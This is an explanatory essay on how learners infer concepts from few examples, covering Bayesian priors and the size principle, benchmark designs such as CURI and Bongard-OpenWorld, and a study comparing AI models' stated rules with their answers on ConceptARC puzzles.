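One reason a learner may prefer a rule is that its description is shorter. Andreas and colleagues write that natural language carries this kind of preference. It is easy to say "left of the circle" and awkward to specify the average saturation of five particular pixels. As a rough calculation, if a language has 30 equally common words, each extra word divides a sentence's probability by 30, so "triangle" starts with an advantage of 30 to 1 over "red triangle". The grue-like "red triangle if at most five objects, blue triangle if more" has nine more words than "red triangle", which puts it about 20 trillion to 1 behind. These figures depend on which words the language has, as one would expect from the philosophical dispute over simplicity.

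A preference for short descriptions is often also a preference for broad ones, because deleting "red" from "red sphere" makes the description shorter and broader. Descriptions with "or" are an exception, since "sphere or green" is both longer and broader than "sphere".

Another source of preference is the learner's training. A model that learned to write captions will tend to write the kinds that were common in its training data. People seem to acquire preferences about words in a similar way. In experiments reported in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), adults saw a single object with a made-up name, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and then picked out other feps. They chose 76% of the objects that matched at the level of "dog", such as dogs of other breeds. Three- and four-year-olds, who answered questions about toys instead of clicking on photographs, accepted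 40%. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the adults' readiness to think of "dog" may be a convention learned through long experience with words, since adults who name an object usually say "dog", not "Dalmatian" or "animal". Making such everyday categories ten times more probable in the researchers' model's prior raised its correlation with the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99, but did not improve its match with the children's.

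The learner's design also makes some features easier to use than others and some rules impossible to represent. *Visual Concept Learning*, by Jia, Abbott and colleagues, describes a system that sorts each photograph into one of 1,000 categories and considers only concepts that match branches of a fixed category tree. The tree has a branch for "dog" but none for "dog on grass", so "dog on grass" has a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise.

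In neural networks, these preferences are usually a matter of degree. For example, Allen and colleagues found in 2025 that vision-language models prefer shape to colour on average. Two-year-olds also prefer shape to colour, texture and size, according to earlier research that Xu and Tenenbaum cite. The result for the models doesn't show that their architecture is responsible, because they had also learned from text and images in which objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Separating the two influences would require training networks with different architectures on the same data.

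### Why four examples count for more than one

A prior is only the starting point. Xu and Tenenbaum combine it with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) · p(h)

Here h is a rule, X is the set of examples, and p(h) is the rule's prior probability. The likelihood p(X | h) is the probability of getting these examples if h is the intended concept. The posterior probability of h is p(X | h) times p(h), scaled so that the values for all the rules add up to 1.

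The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. If someone draws them at random from the concept, and the rule covers |h| images, each of those images has a probability of 1/|h| of being drawn. For n independent draws the likelihood is

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that the rule covers all the examples. Otherwise it is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A rule that covers fewer images makes each of them more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

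Suppose a collection contains 80 pictures of triangles, ten in each of eight colours. "Red triangle" covers 10 pictures and "triangle" covers all 80. Four red triangles have a likelihood of 1/10⁴ under the narrow rule and 1/80⁴ under the broad one, which favours the narrow rule by 8⁴ = 4,096 to 1. If the learner began with prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "triangle", the odds after four examples are 4,096/100, or about 41 to 1, in favour of "red triangle". The table shows how the odds change with each example, assuming these are the only two rules.

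| Red triangles seen | Likelihood ratio for "red triangle" | Odds including the prior | Probability that a blue triangle belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for "triangle" | 99% |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 for "triangle" | 93% |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 for "triangle" | 61% |
| 3 | 512 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 for "red triangle" | 16% |
| 4 | 4,096 to 1 | 41 to 1 for "red triangle" | 2% |

Every example fits "triangle", but the learner abandons that rule because four random triangles would all be red only once in 4,096 times. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a "suspicious coincidence".

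The same reasoning can mislead a learner when the examples share a feature by chance. Suppose half of all bird pictures include a branch, and four example birds all happen to be on branches. The size principle favours "bird on a branch" over "bird" by 2⁴ = 16 to 1. It also favours adding every other irrelevant feature the four pictures share, so the description that lists them all always has the highest likelihood. Only the prior can keep the learner from choosing that description. In the language of 30 equally common words, adding a one-word feature divides a description's prior probability by 30, which is enough to outweigh 16 to 1. If a fifth bird is also on a branch, the advantage rises to 32 to 1 and the best description includes the branch.

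Adults behaved much as the size principle predicts. The share of other dogs they chose fell from 76% to 16% when all three feps were Dalmatians, and rose to 91% when the three were dogs of different breeds. In the children's version, children accepted 40% of the toys at the broader level when the experimenter named a single toy three times, but only 6% when the experimenter named three similar toys once each. So the n in the formula is the number of independent examples, not repetitions of the label. Four frames from one video should likewise count for little more than one picture.

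Later experiments found this narrowing only when people saw the examples at the same time. Lewis and Frank (2018) concluded that the order of the trials mattered but the timing did not.

Jia and colleagues tested the size principle on photographs. They gave their system five positive examples of a concept, had it judge 20 new images, and compared its answers with those of people who had done the same task. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranked the images people accepted above those they rejected, was 72.8 out of 100. The best vision method without the size principle scored 61.7. A version given the true category of every photograph scored 76.2, so recognition errors lowered the system's score by only a few points, even though its classifier named the right category just 41% of the time.

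### When nobody drew the examples from the concept

The formula (1/|h|)ⁿ applies only to examples drawn from the concept. Suppose instead that someone picks four pictures at random from a collection of 1,000 and then labels them. The probability of picking those four in that order is 1/1,000⁴, whichever rule is correct. If all four are red triangles, each is certain to be labelled "yes" under both rules. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1 instead of 4,096 to 1, and the learner should keep its prior of 100 to 1 for "triangle", however many red triangles are picked this way.

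Xu and Tenenbaum describe a further experiment in which people made this distinction. An experimenter named one object, then either named two similar ones herself or asked the participant to point to two more, with a sticker for children who got both right. Participants who pointed chose similar objects to be safe, so both groups saw much the same three examples. Those who pointed generalised more broadly than those who had watched the experimenter choose, as they should if their own choices were weak evidence of the concept's limits. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle inconsistently, although more often when they knew that the examples came from the category.

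A support set can be made in either way. The size principle is appropriate for the shape dataset, where a program draws pictures to fit a caption, but not for a set made by labeling whatever photographs are already on someone's phone. The images may be identical in both cases, and a model that receives them in a prompt often has no information about how they were chosen.

### Two wordings, one likelihood

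Two descriptions with the same extension cover the same images, so |h|, the number of images covered, is the same for both, and every example has the same likelihood under each. The posterior odds between them therefore equal the prior odds, however many examples the learner sees. "Metal cube" and "shiny cube" are such a pair for images from the CLEVR generator. If a model states its concept as "metal cube", the choice of "metal" over "shiny" comes from its prior, not from the support images. An auditor who uses that word to predict how the model will treat a glazed pot, which is shiny but not metal, is relying on that prior.

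Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this problem by assuming that no two meanings have the same extension, so their model learns only what a word applies to. A learner whose hypotheses are sentences can't make that assumption. If a rule has ten wordings, its prior probability is the sum of their probabilities, so a rule that is easy to paraphrase gains an advantage.

Two rules can also have the same likelihood when they cover different scenes. The grue-like rule g requires a red triangle in scenes with up to five objects and a blue triangle in larger scenes. If red and blue are equally common, g covers as many scenes as "contains a red triangle". Any example with at most five objects then has the same likelihood under both rules, so a learner prefers the ordinary rule only because of its higher prior.

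### What L3's loss leaves out

L3's loss does not depend on |h|. It is the sum of −log f(x; w) over the four support pictures, and each term depends only on how well the sentence w fits that picture. Suppose f always returns 0.9 for a picture that fits a sentence and 0.1 for one that doesn't. Then "red triangle", "triangle" and "shape" all have a loss of 0.42 on four red triangles.

A Bayesian learner would minimise a different sum, the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood:

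−log p(h) + n·log |h|

In the example with 80 triangles, the size term n·log |h| is 9.2 for "red triangle" and 17.5 for "triangle", a difference of 8.3, which is the natural logarithm of 4,096. L3's loss includes neither this penalty on breadth nor the prior.

The loss can even be lower for the broader sentence. Any picture that fits "red triangle" also fits "triangle", so a model with consistent probabilities can never give the narrower description a higher probability. If the model leaves slight doubt about the colour, it might give each of four pictures 0.8 for "red triangle" and 0.9 for "triangle", for total losses of 0.89 and 0.42. Adding a blue triangle labelled "no" would reverse the order. It would add 2.3, the negative logarithm of 1 − 0.9, to the loss for "triangle", but only 0.1 to the loss for "red triangle" if the model gave that description a probability of 0.1.

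Without negative examples, only the proposal model q can prevent overly broad descriptions, by not proposing them. It can learn to do this because it is trained on true captions paired with pictures drawn to fit them, and the caption "triangle" would rarely come with four pictures that are all red. If q learned these pairings perfectly, it would reproduce the Bayesian posterior, including the effect of size.

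However, L3 uses q's probabilities only to draw ten candidates and ignores them when it ranks the candidates by loss. Suppose q has learned the odds of 41 to 1 from the example. Each draw then has a 1 in 42 chance of being "triangle", and ten draws have a 21% chance of including it at least once. If the broader sentence always has the lower loss under f, L3 will choose "triangle" in 21% of cases, although its probability under q is only 2%. With 100 draws, it would do so in 91% of cases. This is a worst case, because the real f is noisy and its bias is unknown. Every caption in the dataset also names two objects and a relation, so q is unlikely to generate anything as broad as "shape". Among the six published pairs of descriptions, only the one for the magenta pentagon has an inferred sentence that is simply too broad.

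### Keeping many descriptions at once

An alternative is to keep all the candidate sentences and weight them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) does this, using a language model to propose the candidates. Another call to a language model translates each sentence into a short computer program that determines what the sentence covers. Each candidate's weight is its prior times its likelihood, and the probability that a new item belongs to the concept is the total weight of the candidates that cover it.

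Ellis describes latent-language systems such as L3 as using maximum likelihood to find a single concept. L3 maximises the likelihood of the labels given the images. Maximising the likelihood of the images given the concept would instead always select the narrowest candidate that fits.

The first test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. The likelihood of an example X under a concept C that covers |C| of the numbers from 1 to 100 was

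p(X | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100

for a number in the set, and ε/100 for any other. The small quantity ε lets a concept survive an example that doesn't fit. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, the size principle favours the six powers of two from 2 to 64 over the 50 even numbers by about 4,800 to 1, if one ignores ε. People did rate powers of two as almost certain. They still thought that other even numbers such as 24 might belong, but that odd ones such as 23 almost certainly did not.

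Ellis compared two priors over rules written as English sentences. One was the probability that an existing language model assigned to each sentence. The other was a small network fitted to people's ratings and tested on ratings held out from the fitting. With 50 to 100 candidate sentences, the language model's prior matched people's average ratings fairly well, and the fitted prior matched them very closely. An earlier model of the game had needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was much worse when the hypotheses were Python programs, even with a fitted prior, so a preference for rules that are easy to say in English explains part of the match.

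The second test used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes and data from 1,596 people. The learner labelled small batches of objects and then saw the right answers, both positive and negative. The likelihood had no size term, because negative examples can refute a broad rule directly. With 100 candidates per batch, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. The fitted prior was essential, because the ready-made one was too sensitive to how a sentence was phrased.

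A rival model built its rules from 28 logical components researchers had chosen for this dataset. It couldn't express "shapes with the majority colour", so it could never learn that concept. New participants learned it quickly, and Ellis's model, which can use any English phrase, learned it after two batches.

None of this involved photographs. Ellis restricts the method to symbolic inputs and leaves out concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog". But weighting the rules shows changes in the learner's confidence that a single description hides. In the table of red triangles, "triangle" is the best description after one example and after two, so a learner that reports only its best description would accept a blue triangle equally readily in both cases. A learner that averages over both rules would give the blue triangle a probability of 93% after one example and 61% after two.

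### Whether a human-like prior is enough

A model with the same preferences as people, including its designers, will still sometimes miss the concept the designers meant. Suppose designers mean "triangle" 100 times as often as "red triangle". With the odds at 41 to 1 in favor of "red triangle", about one in 42 of the support sets with four red triangles will come from a designer who meant "triangle". A learner with exactly the right prior will choose "red triangle" every time and get that one wrong.

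People also disagree about what a few examples mean. After seeing three Dalmatians, adults still accepted 16% of the other dogs. Jia and colleagues scored each participant against the other four who had seen the same photographs, and the average was 75.5, where 100 is perfect agreement. They also compared people's answers with those of a program that accepted exactly the images in the category from which the computer had drawn the examples. The answers were very different, and people sometimes generalised beyond that category. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore lose marks if the designers scored it by their own categories.

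People and the model made the same mistake on one of Ellis's logical concepts. The intended rule picked out the largest object in a batch if that object was blue, but both seem to have learned "the largest blue object" instead. The two rules agree whenever the largest object is blue. When it is yellow, the intended rule accepts nothing, while the simpler one accepts the largest of the blue objects. When Ellis fitted the prior to correct answers instead of people's answers, the model became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well.

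## Why a test set can fail to separate rival descriptions

A learner whose prior favours the wrong rule makes errors on a test set only if the set contains an image on which that rule and the intended concept disagree. The chance of this depends on how often the two disagree and how many test images there are.

Suppose they disagree on a share d of the images from some source, and the designers draw m test images from it at random. Each image has a probability of 1 − d of getting the same label under both rules, so the probability that the rules agree on all m images is

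(1 − d)ᵐ

This is also the probability that the rival gets a perfect score.

| Share of images on which the rules disagree | 1 test image | 20 | 60 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 55% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 37% |

A rival description that is wrong about one image in 20 will pass a test of 20 images more than a third of the time. There are usually many rivals. If 100 of them are each wrong about 5% of images, an average of about five will still have perfect scores after 60 test images.

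The m in the formula is the number of test images for one concept, which is often tiny even in a large benchmark. Andreas and colleagues tested their system, L3, on 1,000 images, each from a different task. That is enough to measure L3's average accuracy to within a few points, but it checks each of the 1,000 descriptions against only one test image.

### Right labels by luck

In those tasks, the test picture matched the concept half the time. A description unrelated to the concept will then give the right label half the time, since d is 0.5 and m is 1.

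Such lucky successes could make up a large part of a score. Suppose a system has the right answer in a share k of the tasks and guesses between two labels in the others. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so L3's accuracy of 70% would correspond to k = 0.4. In every 100 tasks, the system would get 40 labels right because it had the answer and another 30 right by luck. This split is a simplification for L3, because a partly correct description can do better than a guess, but it shows that one correct label is weak evidence that the sentence behind it is correct. Of L3's four published sentences that were logically independent of the true ones, two led to right labels and two to wrong ones, the same result that guessing would give on average.

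A model that labels a single picture correctly despite a wrong description may just have guessed right. Adding test images quickly makes this unlikely. With 25 balanced images, random guessing gets a perfect score about once in 33 million attempts. A close rival description is much harder to detect, because it disagrees with the concept on few images.

### Where random negatives fall

L3's caption, "a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon", omitted the pentagon's colour. Only a negative image that shows a magenta triangle to the left of a pentagon of some other colour can expose the omission. If a program draws scenes of four or five objects and picks each object's colour and shape at random from eight colours and eight shapes, only 1% to 2% of its scenes will contain that arrangement. A set of twenty random negatives would include no such image between 70% and 82% of the time.

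Random negatives also allow a learner to score well after recognising only part of a concept, such as the circle in one of L3's concepts. A learner that accepts every picture containing a circle will accept all the positives for that concept. It will also reject between 51% and 59% of the negatives, because that share of random scenes has no circle. Its score on a balanced test is therefore between 76% and 79%, about the same as L3 scored across all concepts when L3 was given the true description. A learner that also recognises that the circle is red, but not what the other object is or where it should be, scores about 96%.

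The same thing happens with photographs. Wu and colleagues point out that if the concept is "animals are running" and the negatives are random images, a model can solve the problem just by recognising animals. Few random photographs show an animal standing still, so few would expose the mistake.

A hard negative is a negative image that a close rival description would wrongly accept, such as a picture of a sleeping dog. If a rival is wrong about one image in 1,000, a designer would need about 700 random images for an even chance of including one that exposes it. Someone who has thought of the rival can look for such an image directly.

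### A benchmark designed around rival rules

The tasks in CURI, the benchmark of short programs that Vedantam and colleagues published in 2020, deliberately give too few examples to determine the concept with certainty. In one illustration the concept is "all objects are blue and have the same size", but the pictures also fit "there are fewer than four objects" and "all objects have the same colour".

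To obtain the concepts, the researchers generated two million programs from their grammar and ran them on 990,000 scenes of two to five objects. They discarded some trivial programs and any that were true of more than 10% of the scenes or of fewer than ten scenes, which left 14,929. The 10% limit makes random negatives especially weak tests. Two concepts that each apply to at most a tenth of the scenes can disagree on at most a fifth of them, and close rivals disagree on far fewer. If a rival wrongly applies to 2% of the negatives, a test with 20 random negatives has a two-in-three chance of missing the error.

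Each support set has five positive and 20 negative images, and so does each test set. The hard negatives come from the following procedure:

1. Choose a concept, with a preference for short ones.
2. Draw five random scenes that fit it.
3. Find other concepts that fit all five scenes.
4. Choose as negatives scenes that fit one of those other concepts but not the chosen one.
5. If there are no such scenes, fill the 20 places with random ones.

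The researchers build the test set by keeping the concept and repeating the other steps with five new positives. A rival description that fitted the support set may still reject one of the new positives if it is too narrow, or accept one of the hard negatives if it is too broad. But 20 negatives can't rule out every rival when there are thousands of other concepts.

For their example tasks, Vedantam and colleagues print one list of the rivals they used to make the hard negatives and another of the concepts that still fit the whole support set. In one example, the intended concept is that a single object's row number is higher than its column number and every other object is in row five. The rivals include "every object has a row number higher than its column number or is brown", and similar versions for yellow and purple. After the 20 negatives, only the intended concept remains on the second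 list, with a probability of almost exactly 1. Random negatives would probably not have ruled out such specific rivals.

### The second metric

Even with hard negatives, Vedantam and colleagues worried that a strong model could get every label right on a small test set "without grasping the concept". They therefore added a second test on 44,787 scenes, three for each concept in the collection, and scored it by mean average precision. For each task, they ranked all the scenes by the model's confidence that they belonged to the concept. At each scene that did belong, they calculated the share of scenes ranked so far that belonged. They averaged these shares within each task, then across tasks.

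Average precision heavily penalizes rivals that are slightly too broad. Suppose 100 of the 44,787 scenes fit the concept, and a rival accepts those 100 and 100 others with equal confidence. The rival accepts every positive and rejects 99.8% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 99.9%. But its average precision is only about 50%, because half of the scenes it accepts don't fit the concept.

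### What a learner can score without the concept

Vedantam and colleagues also asked how well one could do on their tests by using the wrong rules in the best possible way. They compared two ideal Bayesian learners, which consider a list of concepts, weight each by how well it explains the support set, and let them all vote on a new scene u:

p(y | u, D) = Σ p(y | h, u) · p(h | D)

Here y is the label, D is the support set, and the sum runs over every concept h on the list. Each extra symbol in a program multiplies its prior probability by about 0.82. The strong learner's list contains all the concepts used in training and testing, while the weak learner's list contains only the training concepts. In most of the experiments, the correct concept is missing from the weak learner's list, so the learner has to rely on rivals.

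The difference between their scores is called the compositionality gap, because the test concepts are new compositions of familiar parts. The gap also measures how well the benchmark separates the intended concepts from the rivals available in training. If it is small, a learner can get nearly full marks using those rivals.

In the counting experiment, the test concepts used combinations of a property and a number, such as "exactly three squares", that the training concepts omitted. The weak learner scored 14.2 points lower than the strong one in balanced accuracy on the 25 test images, and 34.4 points lower in average precision on the large set. When the test concepts used colours that no training concept mentioned, the gaps were 34.0 and 86.5 points.

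Vedantam and colleagues take the larger gaps as a sign that average precision is the more stringent metric, but part of the difference comes from scale. When the concept is rare, guessing scores 50 in balanced accuracy but close to 0 in average precision. As a share of the range above guessing, the counting gap is 28% in balanced accuracy and roughly 34% in average precision, while the colour gap is 68% and roughly 87%. The large test set still separates the learners better, but its advantage is smaller than in the raw scores.

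The gap in average precision fell by an average of 5.5 points (standard error or deviation 1.4) when random negatives replaced hard ones. The scenes used for this metric apparently stayed the same, so the change of negatives in the support set probably caused the fall. Hard negatives in that set rule out similar training concepts that the weak learner could otherwise have substituted for the target. How hard a concept is to replace therefore depends on the negatives as well as on how its parts differ from those in training.

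The researchers also trained neural networks on these tasks. The following scores are average precision for a relation network, a design that compares the parts of an image in pairs, working from the rendered pictures:

| Test concepts | Hard negatives | Random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| same as in training | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| new, split at random | 58.5 | 65.8 |
| new combinations of property and number | 40.3 | 58.8 |
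| new combinations of colour and material | 47.6 | 64.9 |
| new colours | 14.8 | 16.3 |

Some of these averages are uncertain by five points or more, because they come from only three training runs, which varied a good deal. The negatives also differed during training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the test. Still, the choice of negatives can reverse a conclusion. On the counting task, the best networks outperformed the weak learner with random negatives but fell behind it with hard ones. With random negatives they also came much closer to the strong learner, especially in accuracy on the small test set.

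### Puzzles made from photographs

Bongard problems, puzzles in which two groups of images differ by one concept, depend on negative examples in the same way. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how current models handle these puzzles, includes a problem whose positive side could illustrate either "contains curves" or "has an object in the centre". A solver needs the negative side to choose between them.

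Each of Mikhail Bongard's original 100 problems showed several diagrams and asked the solver to state the rule. Many later versions ask only whether a new image belongs to the positive group. These answers are easy to score, but rival rules can agree on every test image. *RuleForge* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks mostly score either these yes-or-no answers or the stated rule, and leave open whether a model could use its rule to construct new valid examples. Langenfeld and colleagues separately score how well a model classifies images when given the true rule and how well it finds the rule from the images.

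*Bongard-OpenWorld*, the collection of photographic puzzles by Wu and colleagues, has hard negatives that share part of the concept. Each puzzle also has one positive and one negative test image, which the designers choose to be difficult. For the positive test image, annotators propose several candidates, and an image-recognition network measures how much each one resembles the puzzle's six positives. The designers use the least similar candidate, which penalises a model that relies on overall similarity.

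In the original tests, people answered 91.0% of the questions correctly. The best system was SNAIL, a few-shot learner trained on similar puzzles, which scored 64.0%. GPT-4V, which received the photographs directly, scored 54.0%, barely better than guessing. Systems that did better than chance usually scored lower on concepts described in more words, as one would expect if the systems were recognising only part of the concept.

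Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, report 72.7% for GPT-4.1. Without the 12 example images it scored 46.6%, so the test images alone gave it no useful information. Both figures come from 88 questions on the 44 test puzzles, out of 200, whose photographs could still be downloaded in full, so the sampling error is nearly five points either way. Huang and colleagues compare their result with 64.0% for GPT-4V, but the original table lists that score for SNAIL. GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its score doesn't show what those models can do.

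By the formula for guessing, a model would score 72.7% if it had the right answer to 45% of the questions and guessed the rest. Two test images per puzzle are still very few. Even if the hard negatives and difficult positives raise d to 0.3 for a particular rival, that rival will get both images right about half the time. The benchmark can show that one model does better than another on average, but not which concept a model inferred in a given puzzle.

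Other photographic benchmarks call for similar caution. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4V on Bongard-HOI, where the concepts are interactions between people and objects. They did significantly better than the best earlier system but significantly worse than people. *Bongard-RWR+* criticises earlier collections of real images because high-level features are enough to identify their concepts. It uses 5,400 puzzles with finer distinctions taken from Bongard's diagrams.

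*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) scores the player's stated rule instead of relying on a fixed test set. In this game, a player sees scenes of coloured blocks and pyramids, proposes new scenes, predicts their labels and eventually states a rule. The program compares that rule with the hidden one. If the two label any scenes differently, it returns one of those scenes at random, and that single scene is enough to rule out the guess. People found the rule in 73.3% of their games, though their label accuracy was only 53.9%. An agent based on GPT-5 mini won 44.5% of its games, but the two success rates aren't directly comparable because the agent played all 22 of the benchmark's games and people played at most half of them. Low label accuracy doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning, because players choose their own scenes and learn most from those whose labels they can't predict. The procedure works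 only because the program has the intended rule and can compare it with the guess.

### Whether a larger test set is enough

A larger test set can expose rivals that disagree with the concept somewhere in the source. If a rival is wrong about one image in 1,000, a random test set of 5,000 images would expose it more than 99% of the time. Where images and correct labels are easy to produce, as they are for rendered scenes, there is little reason to test a concept on only one or two images.

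But if a rival agrees with the concept on every image the source can produce, d is zero and (1 − d)ᵐ is 1 for any m. CURI's scenes never have more than five objects, so a rule that differs from the concept only on scenes with six or more objects agrees with it on all 44,787 scenes, and would still agree if there were 44 million. "Metal" and "shiny" also agree on every scene, because the CLEVR renderer makes metal objects, and only those, shiny.

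Hard negatives don't solve this either, because designers can only choose them from the images they have, to rule out rivals they can list. Vedantam and colleagues drew theirs from a fixed collection of concepts and scenes. Wu and colleagues depended on what a language model generated and what annotators could find. If nobody thought of a rival, no hard negative is designed to rule it out, though one may do so by chance.

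The error rate on a set of hard negatives is a poor estimate of the error rate in use. A rival description that is wrong about 1% of ordinary images may be wrong about every hard negative. To estimate the error rate in use, an auditor needs a random sample of the images the model will actually receive. Hard negatives are better for finding out which concept the model has inferred.

A rival that disagrees with the concept on very few images often doesn't matter if the model will only be used on images from the same source. But d can change greatly from one source to another. Suppose 3% of the photographs in a web collection show animals that aren't running. "Animals" and "animals are running" then agree on all 20 photographs in a random sample 54% of the time. If the model is installed on a farm camera, and 80% of the camera's pictures show cows standing in a field, the two descriptions will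 disagree on four pictures out of five.

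## Right answers from unintended rules, and whether the stated rule was used

A model can score well on a test set while following a rule the designers did not intend. To look for such cases, evaluators can ask the model to state its rule and grade the rule separately from the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with 480 puzzles drawn on coloured grids. They released the study in October 2025 and later revised and retitled it.

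The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark related to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which many AI developers use to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a test grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right, so lucky guesses are much rarer than with yes-or-no labels, at least when the grid is large.

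### Grading the rule and the answer

The study tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main text condition, the models received each grid as rows of numbers, with 0 to 9 standing for ten colours, and could run Python code. For comparison, the researchers used rules and answers from an earlier study in which people solved the same puzzles as pictures.

They sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the demonstrations and expresses the designers' concept. A correct-unintended rule fits the demonstrations without expressing that concept, which makes it a rival rule. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration.

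One puzzle produced all three kinds of rule. The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid. o3's rule removed every object of the smallest size, which did not fit all the demonstrations.

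The table shows how often each solver produced the correct grid and, for the correct grids only, what kind of rule came with them. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
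| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

### The middle colour

In another puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote exactly that, and o3 gave an equivalent rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Gemini's rule was very similar, and both Claude and Gemini gave the right answer.

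Some invented rows show how Claude's rule can succeed:

| Row of colour codes | Middle colour | Result of Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5, the second smallest of three codes that each appear once |
| 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 | 7, the only code that appears once |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5, again the second smallest |

Demonstrations like the first two rows fit both rules, and only a row like the third distinguishes them. When a row has three different colours in random order, the second smallest code has a one in three chance of being in the middle. Two demonstrations and a test grid of this kind have a 1 in 27 chance of all fitting Claude's rule by accident. That is unlikely for any particular rule, but a model that searches for numerical patterns can try many rules, which makes an accidental fit more likely.

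The rule also depends on colour codes that have nothing to do with the puzzle. Changing the code for the first colour in "2 5 8" from 2 to 9 would leave a picture of the row looking the same, but Claude's rule would now return 8.

Beger and colleagues made a related change in a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in puzzles from the original ARC with symbols such as "!" and "?". Accuracy was 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the numerical encoding. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, so the drop doesn't show how often the model used numerical order. It almost certainly didn't need that order for the puzzles it solved with symbols.

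Other unintended rules did not involve colour codes. One puzzle concerns the bottommost shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This probably works because the shapes above hide some of the bottom shape's cells. The rule also gave the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids, so the existing tests could not expose it. A test with a hollow frame on top of the stack might expose it, because a frame also has a low density.

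The comparison with people has a weakness here, because people saw pictures, which contain no colour codes, and so could not use numerical order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they received the numbers, but point out that earlier claims of humanlike reasoning rested on scores from this same numerical format. That is a fair reply to those claims, but it is still unclear how much of the difference between 27% and 7% comes from the solvers and how much from the format.

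### When the rule is better than the answer

The models did far worse when they received the grids as images, and they now stated an intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, the reverse of the pattern with text. With images, o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The next table gives both percentages for each model. The rule percentages for text are calculated from the study's breakdowns of correct and incorrect answers.

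| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

Given images, the models often inferred the change correctly but misread the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of the o3 answers they examined, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Scoring only the grids would make the models look worse at inferring rules than they are.

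In the text columns, the results for o3 and Gemini fit the study's conclusion that accuracy can overestimate competence when models work from text, but Claude's do not. Claude stated the intended rule about as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was 20 points lower. Its accuracy slightly understates how often it found the intended rule, partly because it sometimes returned a correct grid in the wrong format. Accepting such grids would raise its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

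### How firm the percentages are

The human figure of 7% is the least certain. For 18.8% of people's correct answers, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of these rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, and among the rules they could classify, the figure was 8.9%. Nobody had collected rules for people's wrong answers, so the second table has no row for people.

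Deciding whether a rule captures the intended concept also takes judgment. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance agreement here would be about 49%, so the annotators' agreement was roughly 70% of the way from chance to perfect. Statisticians usually call this substantial agreement, but two annotators still differ on about one rule in seven.

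The models' rules changed from run to run. The researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times with text input and without Python. The overall percentages stayed stable, but for each model only 54% to 56% of the puzzles received the same rule label all three times. Some of this variation must come from the annotators, who don't always agree on how to label a rule, but labels from two runs matched less often (66% to 71%) than two annotators' labels for the same rule. An auditor who reads a rule from one run can't assume that the model will produce the same kind of rule in the next.

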